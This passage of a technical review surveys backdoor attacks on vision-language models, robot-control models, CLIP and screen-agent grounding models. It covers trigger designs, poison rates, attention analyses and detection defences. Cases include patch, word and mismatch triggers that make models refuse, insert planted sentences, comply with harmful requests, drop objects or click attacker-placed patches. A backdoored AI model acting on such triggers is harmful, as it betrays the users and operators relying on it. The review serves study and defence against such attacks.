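If all the attention goes to the image, $\alpha=1$. The limit is then $\ln 4\approx1.39$ for a trigger on four tokens and $\ln 576\approx6.36$ for one that covers all 576. The second figure is the entropy of uniform attention, so a trigger that fills the image doesn't force entropy down. The argument depends on the model attending in the best way for reading the trigger, which training doesn't guarantee, but the experimental results are consistent with it. InternVL2.5 learned a backdoor from the blended trigger without the collapse. It gave the attacker's target on 93.6% of ScienceQA images with that trigger, and Believe Your Eyes caught none of the poisoned examples.

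### Early and late layers

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PurMM*, looked more closely at where in the model the change appears. They used LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 with a similar black square, and the target output was a one-sentence refusal. In their example maps, attention to clean and triggered images looked much the same in the early layers, but in the later layers attention to the triggered image moved to the square. Like Huang and colleagues, they call this "attention hijacking".

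They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the response to the trigger mainly in the middle and later layers. The early layers continue to extract basic visual features, which would explain why the model still does well on ordinary images. But a simpler explanation is that ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so a strong response to it in any layer wouldn't hurt performance on them.

A late shift in attention doesn't show that training changed the late layers either. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they froze the language model and trained only the adapter, a small module that converts image features into tokens for the language model. Attention still separated triggered from clean images best in the language model's middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 24. These may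 simply be the layers where LLaVA-1.5 uses the image to form its answer. That would fit the earlier experiments by Fan and colleagues, in which tampering with image attention did almost no harm in the first two layers and a lot in the middle ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the trigger takes attention away from the user's question. In the middle layers, image tokens normally receive much less attention than text, but with the trigger present, the image's total rose sharply and the text's fell. A heatmap of the image doesn't show this shift, because it shows only how attention is divided within the image. Suppose the image's share of all attention rises from 10% to 40%, and the trigger's share of the image attention rises from 1% to 60%. The heatmap would show a 60-fold increase at the trigger, but the trigger's share of all attention would have risen 240-fold, from 0.1% to 24%.

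Jiang and colleagues went beyond example maps by removing the image tokens that attracted the most attention. Their method groups the tokens in each layer by how much attention they receive and marks the highest group. It selects the marked tokens at or next to a position marked in the later half of the model, sets them to zero, and runs the model again.

For LLaVA on ScienceQA, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 0.8%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to the 87.3% the model reached on clean images without the defence. Setting a random fifth of the image tokens to zero left the attack success rate at 99.2%, so the high-attention tokens contained what the backdoor needed, and general damage to the image doesn't explain the result. The method was less effective on InternVL2.5, where 31.5% of attacks on IconQA and 27.3% on Flickr30k still succeeded.

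The recovery of correct answers also implies that the remaining image tokens still held enough information about the scene to answer most questions. The model failed to use that information when the trigger was present.

This experiment supports the layer pattern better than the maps do. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the check against later layers, LLaVA's accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images after the defence dropped from 83.9% to 75.8%. Tokens that stood out only in early layers were apparently often part of the scene, and removing them deprived the model of useful information.

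### Adding to the answer instead of replacing it

In this section's earlier examples where the target is a complete reply, the model does not need to attend to the scene once it has detected the trigger. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to respond to the trigger by describing the picture correctly and inserting the attacker's phrase somewhere in the description.

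They used BLIP-2, which has an image encoder, an adapter and a language model, and trained only the adapter. The trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel patch in the upper left corner, covering less than 0.8% of the image. In the poisoned examples, they kept the correct caption or answer and inserted a word, a sentence or a web address at a random point in it. They also added a term to the training loss that gets smaller as the vector for each predicted word gets closer to the vector for the right word.

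The backdoored model still described the scene well. The researchers removed the attacker's phrase from the captions and scored the rest with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. On Flickr8k, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time when the target was a sentence. The captions scored 114.3 on triggered images and 114.7 on clean ones, while a clean model scored 113.5 on clean images. Jiang and colleagues' LLaVA, which had learned to replace the whole caption, scored 11.2 on triggered Flickr30k images and 71.2 on clean ones.

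The heatmaps also differed. In one visual question-answering example, the backdoored model's Grad-CAM map was bright both at the trigger and in the area relevant to the question. A clean model's map for the triggered image was concentrated on the relevant area. BLIP-2's image encoder was frozen, so, as with the frozen ViT-Base, the two maps could differ only in their gradients. The difference therefore comes from the trained adapter, not from an encoder that had learned to attend to the trigger.

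Lyu and colleagues set 99% of the image tokens to zero, keeping only those that contained the trigger. The model still usually produced the attacker's phrase, but in their example it followed the phrase with a stock caption about a man in a white shirt. When they set every image token to zero, the model produced only the stock caption. The trigger's tokens were enough to produce the phrase, but the model needed the others to describe the image accurately.

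The training target could explain why attention collapses in one case and not in the other. For an answer with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_N$, an image $x$ and a question $q$, the training loss is

$$\ell=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(o_i\mid o_{<i},x,q)$$

where $o_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $o_i$. If the attacker replaces the answer, every $o_i$ is the same in every poisoned example. Once the model has detected the trigger, looking at the scene can't reduce any term in the sum. If the attacker inserts a phrase, the terms for the caption's own words still depend on the scene, and a model that ignores it pays a penalty. Training then rewards attention to both.

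Some of the results for TrojVLM support this explanation. Removing the extra loss term lowered the CIDEr score on triggered Flickr8k images by only 5.9 points, to 108.4. Most of the model's ability to describe triggered images must therefore have come from something else, most obviously the correct captions in the poisoned examples.

Timing may also contribute. Rong and colleagues took their heatmaps from the first answer token, which on a triggered image is the start of the attacker's sentence. In TrojVLM, the attacker's phrase can appear anywhere in the caption. A ten-word caption has eleven places for it, so the phrase would come first only about one time in eleven. The model might attend to the scene while it generates the caption and to the trigger while it generates the phrase, and a map for the whole answer would show both. Separate maps for each word could settle this.

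The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to the training target alone. Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA and InternVL with LoRA and plotted attention weights, while Lyu and colleagues trained BLIP-2's adapter and used Grad-CAM. A fair test would be to fine-tune the same model twice with the same trigger, once with replaced answers and once with inserted phrases, and compare attention at the first word of the attacker's phrase.

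Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 in six ways. Four of the attacks replaced the answer, and two, including TrojVLM, inserted a phrase into it. Their defence looks for unusually high attention to the image, and they report that it beat pixel-altering defences across the attack types. Inserting a phrase, like replacing the answer, therefore probably draws extra attention to the trigger in LLaVA, although this doesn't show whether the rest of the scene keeps its share of attention.

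### Could the trigger be an attention sink?

Clean models also have attention sinks, which are image tokens that draw attention but hardly affect the answer. Kang and colleagues found that sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B appear as early as layer 2 and persist to the last layer. Sinks are slightly more common in the background than chance would suggest. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. A heatmap with a bright spot far from the object the user asked about could therefore come from a model with no backdoor.

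An attention sink that appears with or without the trigger would lower attention entropy for both clean and triggered images, so it can't explain how Believe Your Eyes distinguished them in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5.

It is harder to rule out that a plain black square itself becomes a sink, but Rong and colleagues' results with other triggers count somewhat against this, since the effect didn't require a plain patch or a fixed location. When they replaced the black square with a fine checkerboard, the method still caught 95.8% of the poisoned examples, though precision fell to 80.1%. When they moved the black square to a random position in each image, it caught 93.1%, with 92.9% precision.

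Any conspicuous patch might also attract attention in a clean model, but Rong and colleagues measured entropy only in models trained on poisoned data. Lyu and colleagues showed a triggered image to a clean model, but they presented only one example and used Grad-CAM instead of attention weights.

Kang and colleagues' method for identifying sinks offers another way to check why a trigger attracts attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink token has extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533 of its vector. The researchers divide the larger of these two absolute values by the root mean square of the whole vector and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. In a backdoored LLaVA, a low result for the trigger's tokens would mean that the trigger attracts attention for some reason other than being a sink.

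Removing sinks should also affect a model differently from removing triggers. Masking sinks harmed LLaVA's performance far less than masking the same number of random image tokens. When Jiang and colleagues removed the high-attention tokens from triggered images, most of the answers changed. The trigger's tokens clearly matter in a way that ordinary sinks don't, but deleting them also deletes the trigger, which would stop the backdoor however the model processed it.

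Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the attention and leaving the image alone. They gradually mixed the attention from the output tokens to the image with a uniform distribution:

$$a'_j=(1-\lambda)\,a_j+\lambda\,\frac{A}{T}$$

Here $a_j$ is the original weight on image token $j$, $A$ is the total weight on the image and $T$ is the number of image tokens. The attack success rate fell quickly as $\lambda$ rose. At $\lambda=1$, when every image token had the same weight, the backdoor no longer worked. Altering the pixels had reduced the attack success rate only slightly.

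Uniform attention also prevents the model from picking out the parts of the scene it needs, so this result alone could reflect general disruption. The researchers therefore blocked attention only to the image tokens with unusually high weights, and only in the layers after those used for detection. The backdoor stopped working, while the model still responded to the content of the image. The earlier layers had access to the trigger, but what they passed on was not enough to produce the attacker's target, so the backdoor in this model depended on continued attention to those tokens in the later layers. The same experiment on LLaVA-NeXT would be a harder test, because the patch didn't produce the usual drop in entropy in that model.

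## Triggers made partly or wholly of language

The trigger of a backdoored vision-language model can be a word, a word combined with a patch, or a disagreement between the question and the picture. An image heatmap can't show that a model is responding to a word in the question, because it divides importance among the regions of the picture. Researchers have to change the text as well as the image to find out what such a model responds to.

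### A word and a patch together

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, and some of its triggers are split between the image and the text. The simplest of these combines a small patch of random noise in the image with an invented word in the user's instruction. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones (roughly 1%). Every poisoned example contained both the patch and the word. They then measured the attack success rate with the word alone, the patch alone and both together.

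| Attacker's target | LLaVA, word | LLaVA, patch | LLaVA, both | Qwen, word | Qwen, patch | Qwen, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Planted sentence after the answer | 99.3% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% |
| "Banana" instead of "car" | 74.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% |
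| Description of the Mona Lisa | 98.7% | 0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% |

The word alone usually worked as well as the full trigger, while the patch alone did almost nothing. The patch helped most when the model had to rename an object in the picture, but it added only nine percentage points in Qwen and three in LLaVA.

The presence of the word seems to have stopped the model from learning the patch. The difficulty of learning the patch from only 200 examples may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When LLaVA was trained with the patch as the only trigger, it never produced the refusal at a poison rate of 1%, but produced it 99.0% of the time at about 5%. Longer training at 1%, for up to five epochs, did teach this patch-only model to respond, at least for targets that didn't depend on the content of the picture. In the model trained on both halves of the trigger, the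 patch alone almost never worked, however long the training lasted.

The benchmark's heatmaps show only triggers that are entirely in the image, so they don't cover triggers that use language. They are Grad-CAM maps from LLaVA's image encoder for two photographs. With a patch, the bright area was sharply concentrated on the trigger. With a faint picture blended over the whole photograph, it was more spread out. With both triggers, the map was more diffuse over the main objects than a clean model's map. The blended trigger produced the stronger backdoor despite its less concentrated map. At a 1% poison rate, it worked 97.3% of the time, while the patch failed.

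A similar map for the combined trigger could easily mislead. Readers would probably conclude that a bright patch caused the refusal, although removing the patch from Qwen's input lowered the success rate only from 100% to 99.8%. If the patch were dark, the map still wouldn't show that the word was responsible.

### A robot that responds to the mark

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite imbalance. They attacked OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The trigger combined a red mark in the corner of the camera image with the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. The attacker wanted the gripper to open within 0.05 seconds, making the robot drop whatever it was carrying.

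The researchers trained separate models on the word, the mark and the combination, with three training runs for each setting. The table shows the average attack success rates in simulation.

| Share of demonstrations poisoned | Word only | Mark only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 31.2% | 98.7% | 98.2% |

The averages for the word hide a split between runs in which the model learned the word well and runs in which it hardly learned it at all. At 1.25%, the standard deviation over the three runs was 57.3 points. Three percentages that average 66.7% can vary that much only if two are close to 100% and the third is close to zero. At 0.31%, the standard deviation of 53.1 points likewise implies one run above 90% and two near zero.

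To see whether the word or the mark mattered in a model trained on both, Xu and colleagues removed one at a time. The attack still succeeded every time without the word, but only 1.0% of the time without the mark.

They conclude that the word contributes little, but another of their results suggests that it may help when the mark is in an unfamiliar place. When they moved the mark to the centre of the image, the success rate fell to 0.5% in a model trained on the mark alone, but only to 31.0% in the model trained on both, with the word still in the instruction. Testing the displaced mark without the word in the same model would show whether the word made the difference.

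### Removing one half at a time

In both experiments, removing a half was enough to establish which half mattered, without a heatmap. Removal shows what the model would have done without that half, and it works equally well for words and pixels. A heatmap can at best show how the model divides its response among the parts of one image.

A full test has four conditions: neither half, text only, image only and both. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) use these to divide the credit between the halves with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Let $v$ be the attack success rate with the halves listed in brackets. (They use a score for how closely the output resembles the attacker's target, but the calculation is the same.) The image half's contribution is

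$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

This averages the effect of adding the image half to a clean input and the effect of adding it when the text half is already there. Swapping $I$ and $T$ gives the text half's contribution. A separate number measures whether the halves do more together than the sum of what they do alone:

$$\text{interaction}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

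The interaction matters because some attackers want a backdoor that needs both halves of the trigger. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, found that models trained only on the full trigger generally learned to respond to one half, usually the word. They therefore added training examples that paired one half of the trigger with the normal answer. With plain coloured patches, the word alone still set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions on average. With their best patch, which they designed to register clearly in the model's frozen object detector, the full trigger worked 98.3% of the time and the word alone 1.1%.

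*BackdoorVLM* also tried adding such half-trigger examples. The next table applies the two formulas to its results for the fixed refusal and to the *DropVLA* model trained on both halves. The table assumes a false activation rate of zero, as *BackdoorVLM* reports for the models trained without the extra examples. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Text contribution | Image contribution | Interaction |
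|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 99.8% | 0% | 100% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with half-trigger examples | 79.1% | 0% | 81.7% | 80.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with half-trigger examples | 9.8% | 0% | 93.6% | 51.7 | 41.9 | 83.8 |
| OpenVLA | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 99.5 | −1.0 |

The two rows for Qwen show why testing the patch alone isn't enough. The patch alone never produced the refusal in either model, but it was irrelevant in the first model, while the backdoor in the second rarely worked without it. *BackdoorVLM* takes the results with half-trigger examples as further evidence that text dominates, because the word alone still did better than the patch alone. That is a fair description of LLaVA, but in Qwen removing the patch lowered the success rate by almost 84 points, so the model had learned to use both the word and the patch.

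These tests identify what a model responds to, which may differ from what the attacker used in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Skin* that an altered image can set off a backdoor planted only through text, because the model converts both kinds of input into the same kind of vector.

### Why different halves win

One possible reason is the amount of poisoned data, though the percentages are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues had 432 demonstrations, so 0.31% is about one demonstration, with a single instruction containing the added word but dozens of camera images containing the mark. The 1% in *BackdoorVLM* is about 200 separate conversations, which give a model far more chances to learn a word. This could explain why the word was unreliable in the robot at low poison rates. But if the robot model trained on both halves had the study's default poison rate of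 5%, the amount of data doesn't explain why it didn't respond to the word, because models trained on the word alone learned it perfectly at that rate.

The image-editing experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the amount of data isn't decisive. They trained InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, to produce a fixed image when it received a trigger with a text half and an image half. Across three trigger pairs and poison rates from 1% to 10%, the text half's contribution was between 0.74 and 1.00 on their scale, and the image half's was at most 0.14. The image triggers did work in models trained on them alone, but only 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the text triggers.

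Their proposed explanation is that the text gives training a stronger and more consistent signal. A toy model shows how even a moderate advantage could become overwhelming. Suppose the word has signal strength $a$ and the patch has signal strength $b$, and the model gives the attacker's target with probability $p$, which rises with the score $aw_T+bw_I$ through the logistic function. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step changes the weights by

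$$\Delta w_T=\eta\,a(1-p),\qquad \Delta w_I=\eta\,b(1-p)$$

If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $a:b$, and their contributions to the score, $aw_T$ and $bw_I$, are in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. A word whose signal is five times as strong as the patch's therefore supplies 25/26 of the score, or about 96%. As $p$ approaches 1, both updates shrink towards zero, so the model learns little more about the patch from further training.

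The robot model probably differs because of timing. In a poisoned demonstration, the word is in the instruction throughout, but the mark appears only once the gripper is supposed to open. Xu and colleagues poisoned roughly half of the time steps in each selected demonstration, so the word also accompanies many normal movements, and the mark is a much better guide to when the gripper should open. In effect, the early part of each poisoned demonstration is a half-trigger example that trains the model not to rely on the word. In *BackdoorVLM*'s original training set, the word and the patch always appear together, so each predicts the target perfectly and the model can use whichever is easier to learn.

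The models and tasks differ in other ways too. A robot's instruction stays the same while its camera image keeps changing, and a model trained to control movement may depend more on vision than one trained to answer questions. An experiment that always showed the word and the mark during the same time steps would separate the effect of timing from these differences.

### A mismatch between question and picture

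Some triggers can't be divided into halves. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a mismatch between the question and the picture. If the picture shows a cat and the user asks about a dog, the backdoored model answers "Bomb". It answers normally when asked about a dog in a picture of a dog or a cat in a picture of a cat.

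| | Picture of a cat | Picture of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a cat | Normal answer | "Bomb" |
| Question about a dog | "Bomb" | Normal answer |

The contribution score fails to detect this pattern. Suppose the original input is a picture of a cat with a matching question, and the two halves of the trigger are changing the picture to a dog and changing the question to one about a dog. Either change alone sets off the backdoor, but both together don't, so $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(I)=v(T)=1$ and $v(I,T)=0$. Each half's contribution is then $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(0-1)=0$ even though the backdoor works perfectly, and only the interaction, which is −2, reveals it.

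The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,000 clean examples and up to 250 mismatched ones. When they altered the object named in the question, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of test examples in Llama 3.2 Vision and 99.9% in Qwen2-VL-7B. It activated falsely on 0.03% and 0.06% of matching questions about the same kinds of objects. The success rates are somewhat inflated because an example counts as a success if any one of several mismatches works. If each mismatch worked 60% of the time independently, at least one of five would work 99% of the time.

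A model trained on altered questions might have learned some quirk of those questions instead of the mismatch between question and picture. To check, Zhong and colleagues tested such models on the original questions with altered pictures. On one data set, the attack on objects still succeeded between 77% and 92% of the time, so the models had mostly learned to compare the question with the picture. But they hadn't learned a general concept of mismatch. When models trained on wrong colours were tested on wrong objects, or the reverse, the attack succeeded at most 21% of the time.

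The attention maps come from LLaVA-1.5 and one picture of a cat wearing a green tie. For each layer, they show the most active attention head in a clean model and in a backdoored one. Both models answered "green" when asked what colour tie the cat was wearing. In layers 9 and 13, the backdoored model attended more to the cat, while the clean model attended mainly to the tie. In deeper layers, the maps looked similar.

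When the question named a dog instead, the clean model still answered "green" and the backdoored one answered "Bomb". With this question, the backdoored model attended more to the cat in the deeper layers as well. The extra attention fell on the head, face and body in layers 9, 11 and 27, on the ears in layers 19 and 23, and on a foot in layer 32.

The model can't detect a mismatch between the question and the image without identifying the animal, so attention to the cat would be part of the backdoor. The model would also have reason to attend to the cat when the question matches, since it has to compare the two to tell whether they agree. The usual test of whether a heatmap is bright on the trigger or on a real object therefore doesn't work here, because the cat is a real object and also part of the trigger. The hypothetical case of the learned position is similar.

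These maps are weak evidence that the model works this way, because they cover a single picture and one head per layer, and Zhong and colleagues give no measurements. A clean model trained to correct users' mistakes might also attend to the cat before replying that there is no dog. A clearer test would be to replace the cat with a dog, leave the tie unchanged, and check whether the answer returns to "green" and the extra attention in the deeper layers disappears. Covering the cat wouldn't be a clear test, because the question would still ask about a dog that isn't in the picture.

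### Attention inside a text encoder

When the trigger consists entirely of words, researchers can examine attention between the words. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as comparable vectors. Image generators and other systems use this encoder to process text, so a backdoor in it can affect them even when there is no input image on which to map attention.

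They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads and calculated each token's share. In 375 clean samples, most of the attention went to the start-of-text token, the usual attention sink. In 375 triggered samples, it was concentrated on the trigger word instead. They also gave a clean model one of the same triggered prompts, and it still attended mainly to the start-of-text token. This makes it less likely that the trigger word drew attention simply because it was conspicuous, but the comparison covers only one prompt. Lyu's four-way comparison in BERT is a stronger version of the same test.

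Wang and colleagues connect this shift to the encoder's output vectors, which became very similar across all tokens in triggered samples, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. This would happen if nearly all of every token's attention went to the trigger word, because each token would then receive almost the same content.

Attention to the start-of-text token doesn't have the same effect in a clean sample. They explain this mathematically by assuming that this token contributes a much shorter vector than ordinary words do, while the trigger's vector is of ordinary length. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention to the start-of-text token, whose vector has length 0.05, and 10% to words whose vectors have length 1. The start-of-text token then contributes at most 0.045 and the words up to 0.1. If the trigger receives that 90% instead and its vector has length 1, it contributes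 0.9, far more than the rest of the prompt. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator token also combines a high attention weight with a short vector.

The shift in attention and the similarity between tokens increased together as the model learned the backdoor. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether blocking attention to the trigger word would disable the backdoor. They did train some models with a penalty on similarity between tokens. With the strongest penalty, the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time, and their detector, which looks for this similarity, caught 97.1% of the backdoored models.

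The detector works without the trigger word, so it searches for an artificial token vector that makes all the other tokens similar. It can find one in OpenAI's original CLIP too. When the researchers added that vector to different prompts for an image generator, the generator produced nearly identical pictures regardless of the rest of the text, although nobody had knowingly planted a backdoor. They therefore added a check on how smoothly the search objective varies around the vector, since it tended to be smoother in backdoored models. Even with this check, about one in eight of the CLIP models that the detector flagged was clean.

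## Grounding models told to find one object and made to find another

A grounding model takes a picture and a description of something in it, such as "the man on the left" or "the search button", and returns that thing's location, either as a box around it or as a point to click. When the models in the last two sections refused a question or inserted a planted sentence, researchers turned to heatmaps because the answer didn't show which part of the picture had caused the behavior. A grounding model's answer is itself a location, so if the user asks for the search button and the model returns the coordinates of a small patch of noise, its choice is clear without a heatmap. A heatmap might still help explain how the model arrived at that choice.

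### Scoring a location

Researchers usually compare the predicted box with a reference box using the overlap score that Lin and colleagues used for heatmaps. By convention, a prediction counts as correct if the score exceeds 0.5, so a box of the right size can be off to one side by just under a third of its width. The same score measures accuracy when the reference box surrounds the user's object and attack success when it surrounds the attacker's target. For computer screens, it is often enough for the centre of the predicted box to fall inside the right element.

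The attack success rate is harder to inflate for a grounding model than for a classifier, which can score perfectly by giving every picture the attacker's label. In a grounding attack, the attacker's location changes from picture to picture, so a model that has only learned to prefer one spot will rarely hit it. Some hits will still happen by chance, so the clean model's rate matters here too.

### A screen agent that clicks the trigger

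In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that locate buttons and text fields for screen agents, programs that operate a phone or computer for a user. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on about 65,000 grounding examples and poisoned 10% of them. In each poisoned example, they added a patch of noise 20 pixels wide at a random position in the screenshot and replaced the correct answer with the patch's location, but left the description of the element unchanged.

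The test was ScreenSpot, a set of more than 1,200 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. When the trigger was present, the clean model returned the trigger's location 3.3% of the time and the poisoned model 94.1% of the time. On ordinary screens, the poisoned model found the right element 71.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the clean model. The poisoned model had therefore learned a backdoor by the behavioural definition.

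The poisoned model located the trigger more reliably than the elements users wanted. The trigger is probably easier to find because it always has nearly the same texture, while a user may name any of thousands of elements. The gap also appeared in LLaVA-NeXT, which was much worse at the task overall. Its poisoned version found the right element on 41.4% of ordinary screens but hit the trigger 60.1% of the time.

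Ye and colleagues also tested a setup in which GPT-4o plans each step and describes the element to click, and the poisoned Qwen2-VL-2B only locates it. On web tasks the agent acted on the trigger 82.2% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the grounding model was clean. Nobody had tampered with the planner, so the fault must lie in the grounding step. On desktop tasks the rate was only 39.0%, perhaps because those screenshots had a much higher resolution than the training data.

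### Freezing one part at a time

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout that most vision-language models have. An image encoder and a small adapter turn the picture into tokens, and the user's text joins those tokens only in the language model. This layout lets researchers test which part of the model can learn a backdoor. Ye and colleagues froze the language part and trained only the vision part on the poisoned data, then did the reverse.

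The table gives attack success rates. The last two rows come from agents that the researchers had fine-tuned further on clean data from a mobile shopping task.

| Model | Clean | Both parts poisoned | Vision part only | Language part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.3% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.0% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.7% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
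| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.5% | 60.1% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, after shopping data | 3.1% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after shopping data | 2.6% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |

The vision part is enough, even though it never receives the instruction, because this backdoor sends every instruction to the same place. The vision part could give the patch features that the unchanged language part matches to whichever element the user names.

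Freezing one part of the model shows what the other can learn on its own, but not which part carries the backdoor when both can change. Here, either could carry most of it. In the fine-tuned agents based on the smaller model, 72.5% of attacks still worked when both parts had been poisoned, about the same as when only the vision part had been and far more than the 16.8% when only the language part had been. The surviving backdoor was therefore probably in the vision part. A more direct test would be to replace the fully poisoned model's vision part with a clean one and measure how much of the backdoor remained.

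Ye and colleagues conclude that backdoors in the vision part last longer. Their other defence experiment supported this. Further training on clean grounding data, equal to 30% of the original amount, cut the success rate of the language-only backdoor from about 80% to 40%, while even 50% hardly affected the vision-only one. But if clean fine-tuning mostly changes the language part, a backdoor in the vision part would survive just because nothing had overwritten it. Ye and colleagues used LoRA for the downstream agents and acknowledge that full fine-tuning might erase the trigger. Model size also matters, since the language-only backdoor kept a 50.0% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model.

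The freezing experiments also limit what an attention map could show. With the vision part frozen, the attack still succeeds 77.2% of the time, but a map of that part's attention weights would contain no trace of what the model learned, as with the frozen ViT-Base. With the language part frozen, its attention can change only because the incoming image tokens have changed, so a bright trigger in one of its late layers would result from training elsewhere in the model.

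*VisualTrap* contains no attention maps, and its only evidence for the backdoor is where the agent clicks. Its appendices show the triggers and more examples of wrong clicks, with a red mark where the agent clicked and a green mark where it should have.

### Whether the instruction still controls the click

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, planted a similar backdoor in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with an icon at a random position as the trigger. The poisoned agent clicked inside the icon 99.4% of the time, and a clean agent shown the same icon clicked it 0.6% of the time. The researchers wanted to detect the backdoor while the agent was running, but they considered the agent's attention unsafe to trust because the agent might be compromised. So they changed the input and measured how far the agent's internal state moved just before it chose an action.

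After a first screening for unusual internal states, Kou and colleagues ran two tests. One replaced the instruction with others that named different elements on the screen, and the other blurred up to four regions, one at a time. They compared the effects with those on clean screens and set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

For this backdoor, the instruction test alone detected 96.5% of the successful attacks, and the blurring test alone detected 43.5%. The blurring test probably did worse because an agent without a backdoor also depends heavily on one region. If it correctly clicks "Save", blurring the "Save" button should change its internal state a good deal. The backdoored agent differs in that changing the instruction to name another button hardly affects it.

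A grounding model that works properly should produce a heatmap with a single bright spot, so a spot on the trigger is more informative if it stays there when the user asks for something else. A figure with one screenshot and one instruction can't show whether it does.

The heatmaps in this study usually located the trigger. Kou and colleagues used a gradient-based score to propose regions for blurring, and the centre of the top-ranked region was inside the icon in 94.5% of correct alarms. But this depended on the attacker's target. In another backdoor, the same icon made the agent type a planted string instead of clicking. The detector caught 99.9% of those attacks, yet the region it returned, whose blurring had the largest effect, was centred on the trigger in only 49.4% of correct alarms.

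A heatmap can also change while the agent's choice stays the same. *SlowBA* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a screen agent reason for longer before it acts. In two examples, Grad-CAM maps became more diffuse when the trigger was present, so someone who expected every backdoor to pull attention onto the trigger would misread them. In one case study, the agent's response grew from 163 to 419 tokens but the final action was the same, so checking only that action would miss the backdoor.

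### A third object chosen by the attacker

In *VisualTrap* the agent clicks on the trigger itself. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the trigger from the target. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, which a second network computes for each picture from a description of the attacker's object. In one example the user asks for the French fries and the model returns the hamburger. The attacker can choose a different object every time, including kinds that were never targets in training.

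The main test used RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions of the people and things in them. With 5% of the training data poisoned, LLaVA-1.5-7B returned the attacker's object on 58.9% of triggered pictures. On ordinary pictures it found the user's object 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% for a clean model. The table compares this attack with three controls on LLaVA, using RefCOCO, a second photograph collection and screenshots of web pages.

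| Condition | RefCOCO | Flickr30k Entities | Web screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAG | 58.9% | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| Poisoned with one fixed trigger per target | 3.2% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Clean model, random object | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation without a poisoned model | 3.9% | 16.7% | 4.7% |

The fixed-trigger method, One-to-N, comes from work on classifiers. It needs a separate pattern for each target, so it has none for a new target that the attacker names. It scores 3.2%, barely above the 2.0% that a clean model scores by locating an object at random, so the attacked model had hardly learned the backdoor planted in it.

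Such a model would be useful for testing heatmaps. If its maps moved like those of the model with the 58.9% success rate, the movement would reflect exposure to poisoned data, not a working backdoor. This comparison would be fairer than the one between AlexNet and other networks because both models are versions of LLaVA. But fixed triggers don't always fail this badly. For three other methods, Li and colleagues reused the trigger of whichever trained target was closest in meaning to the new one. These methods reached between 42.5% and 47.8% on InternVL-2.5-8B, compared with 66.9% for IAG.

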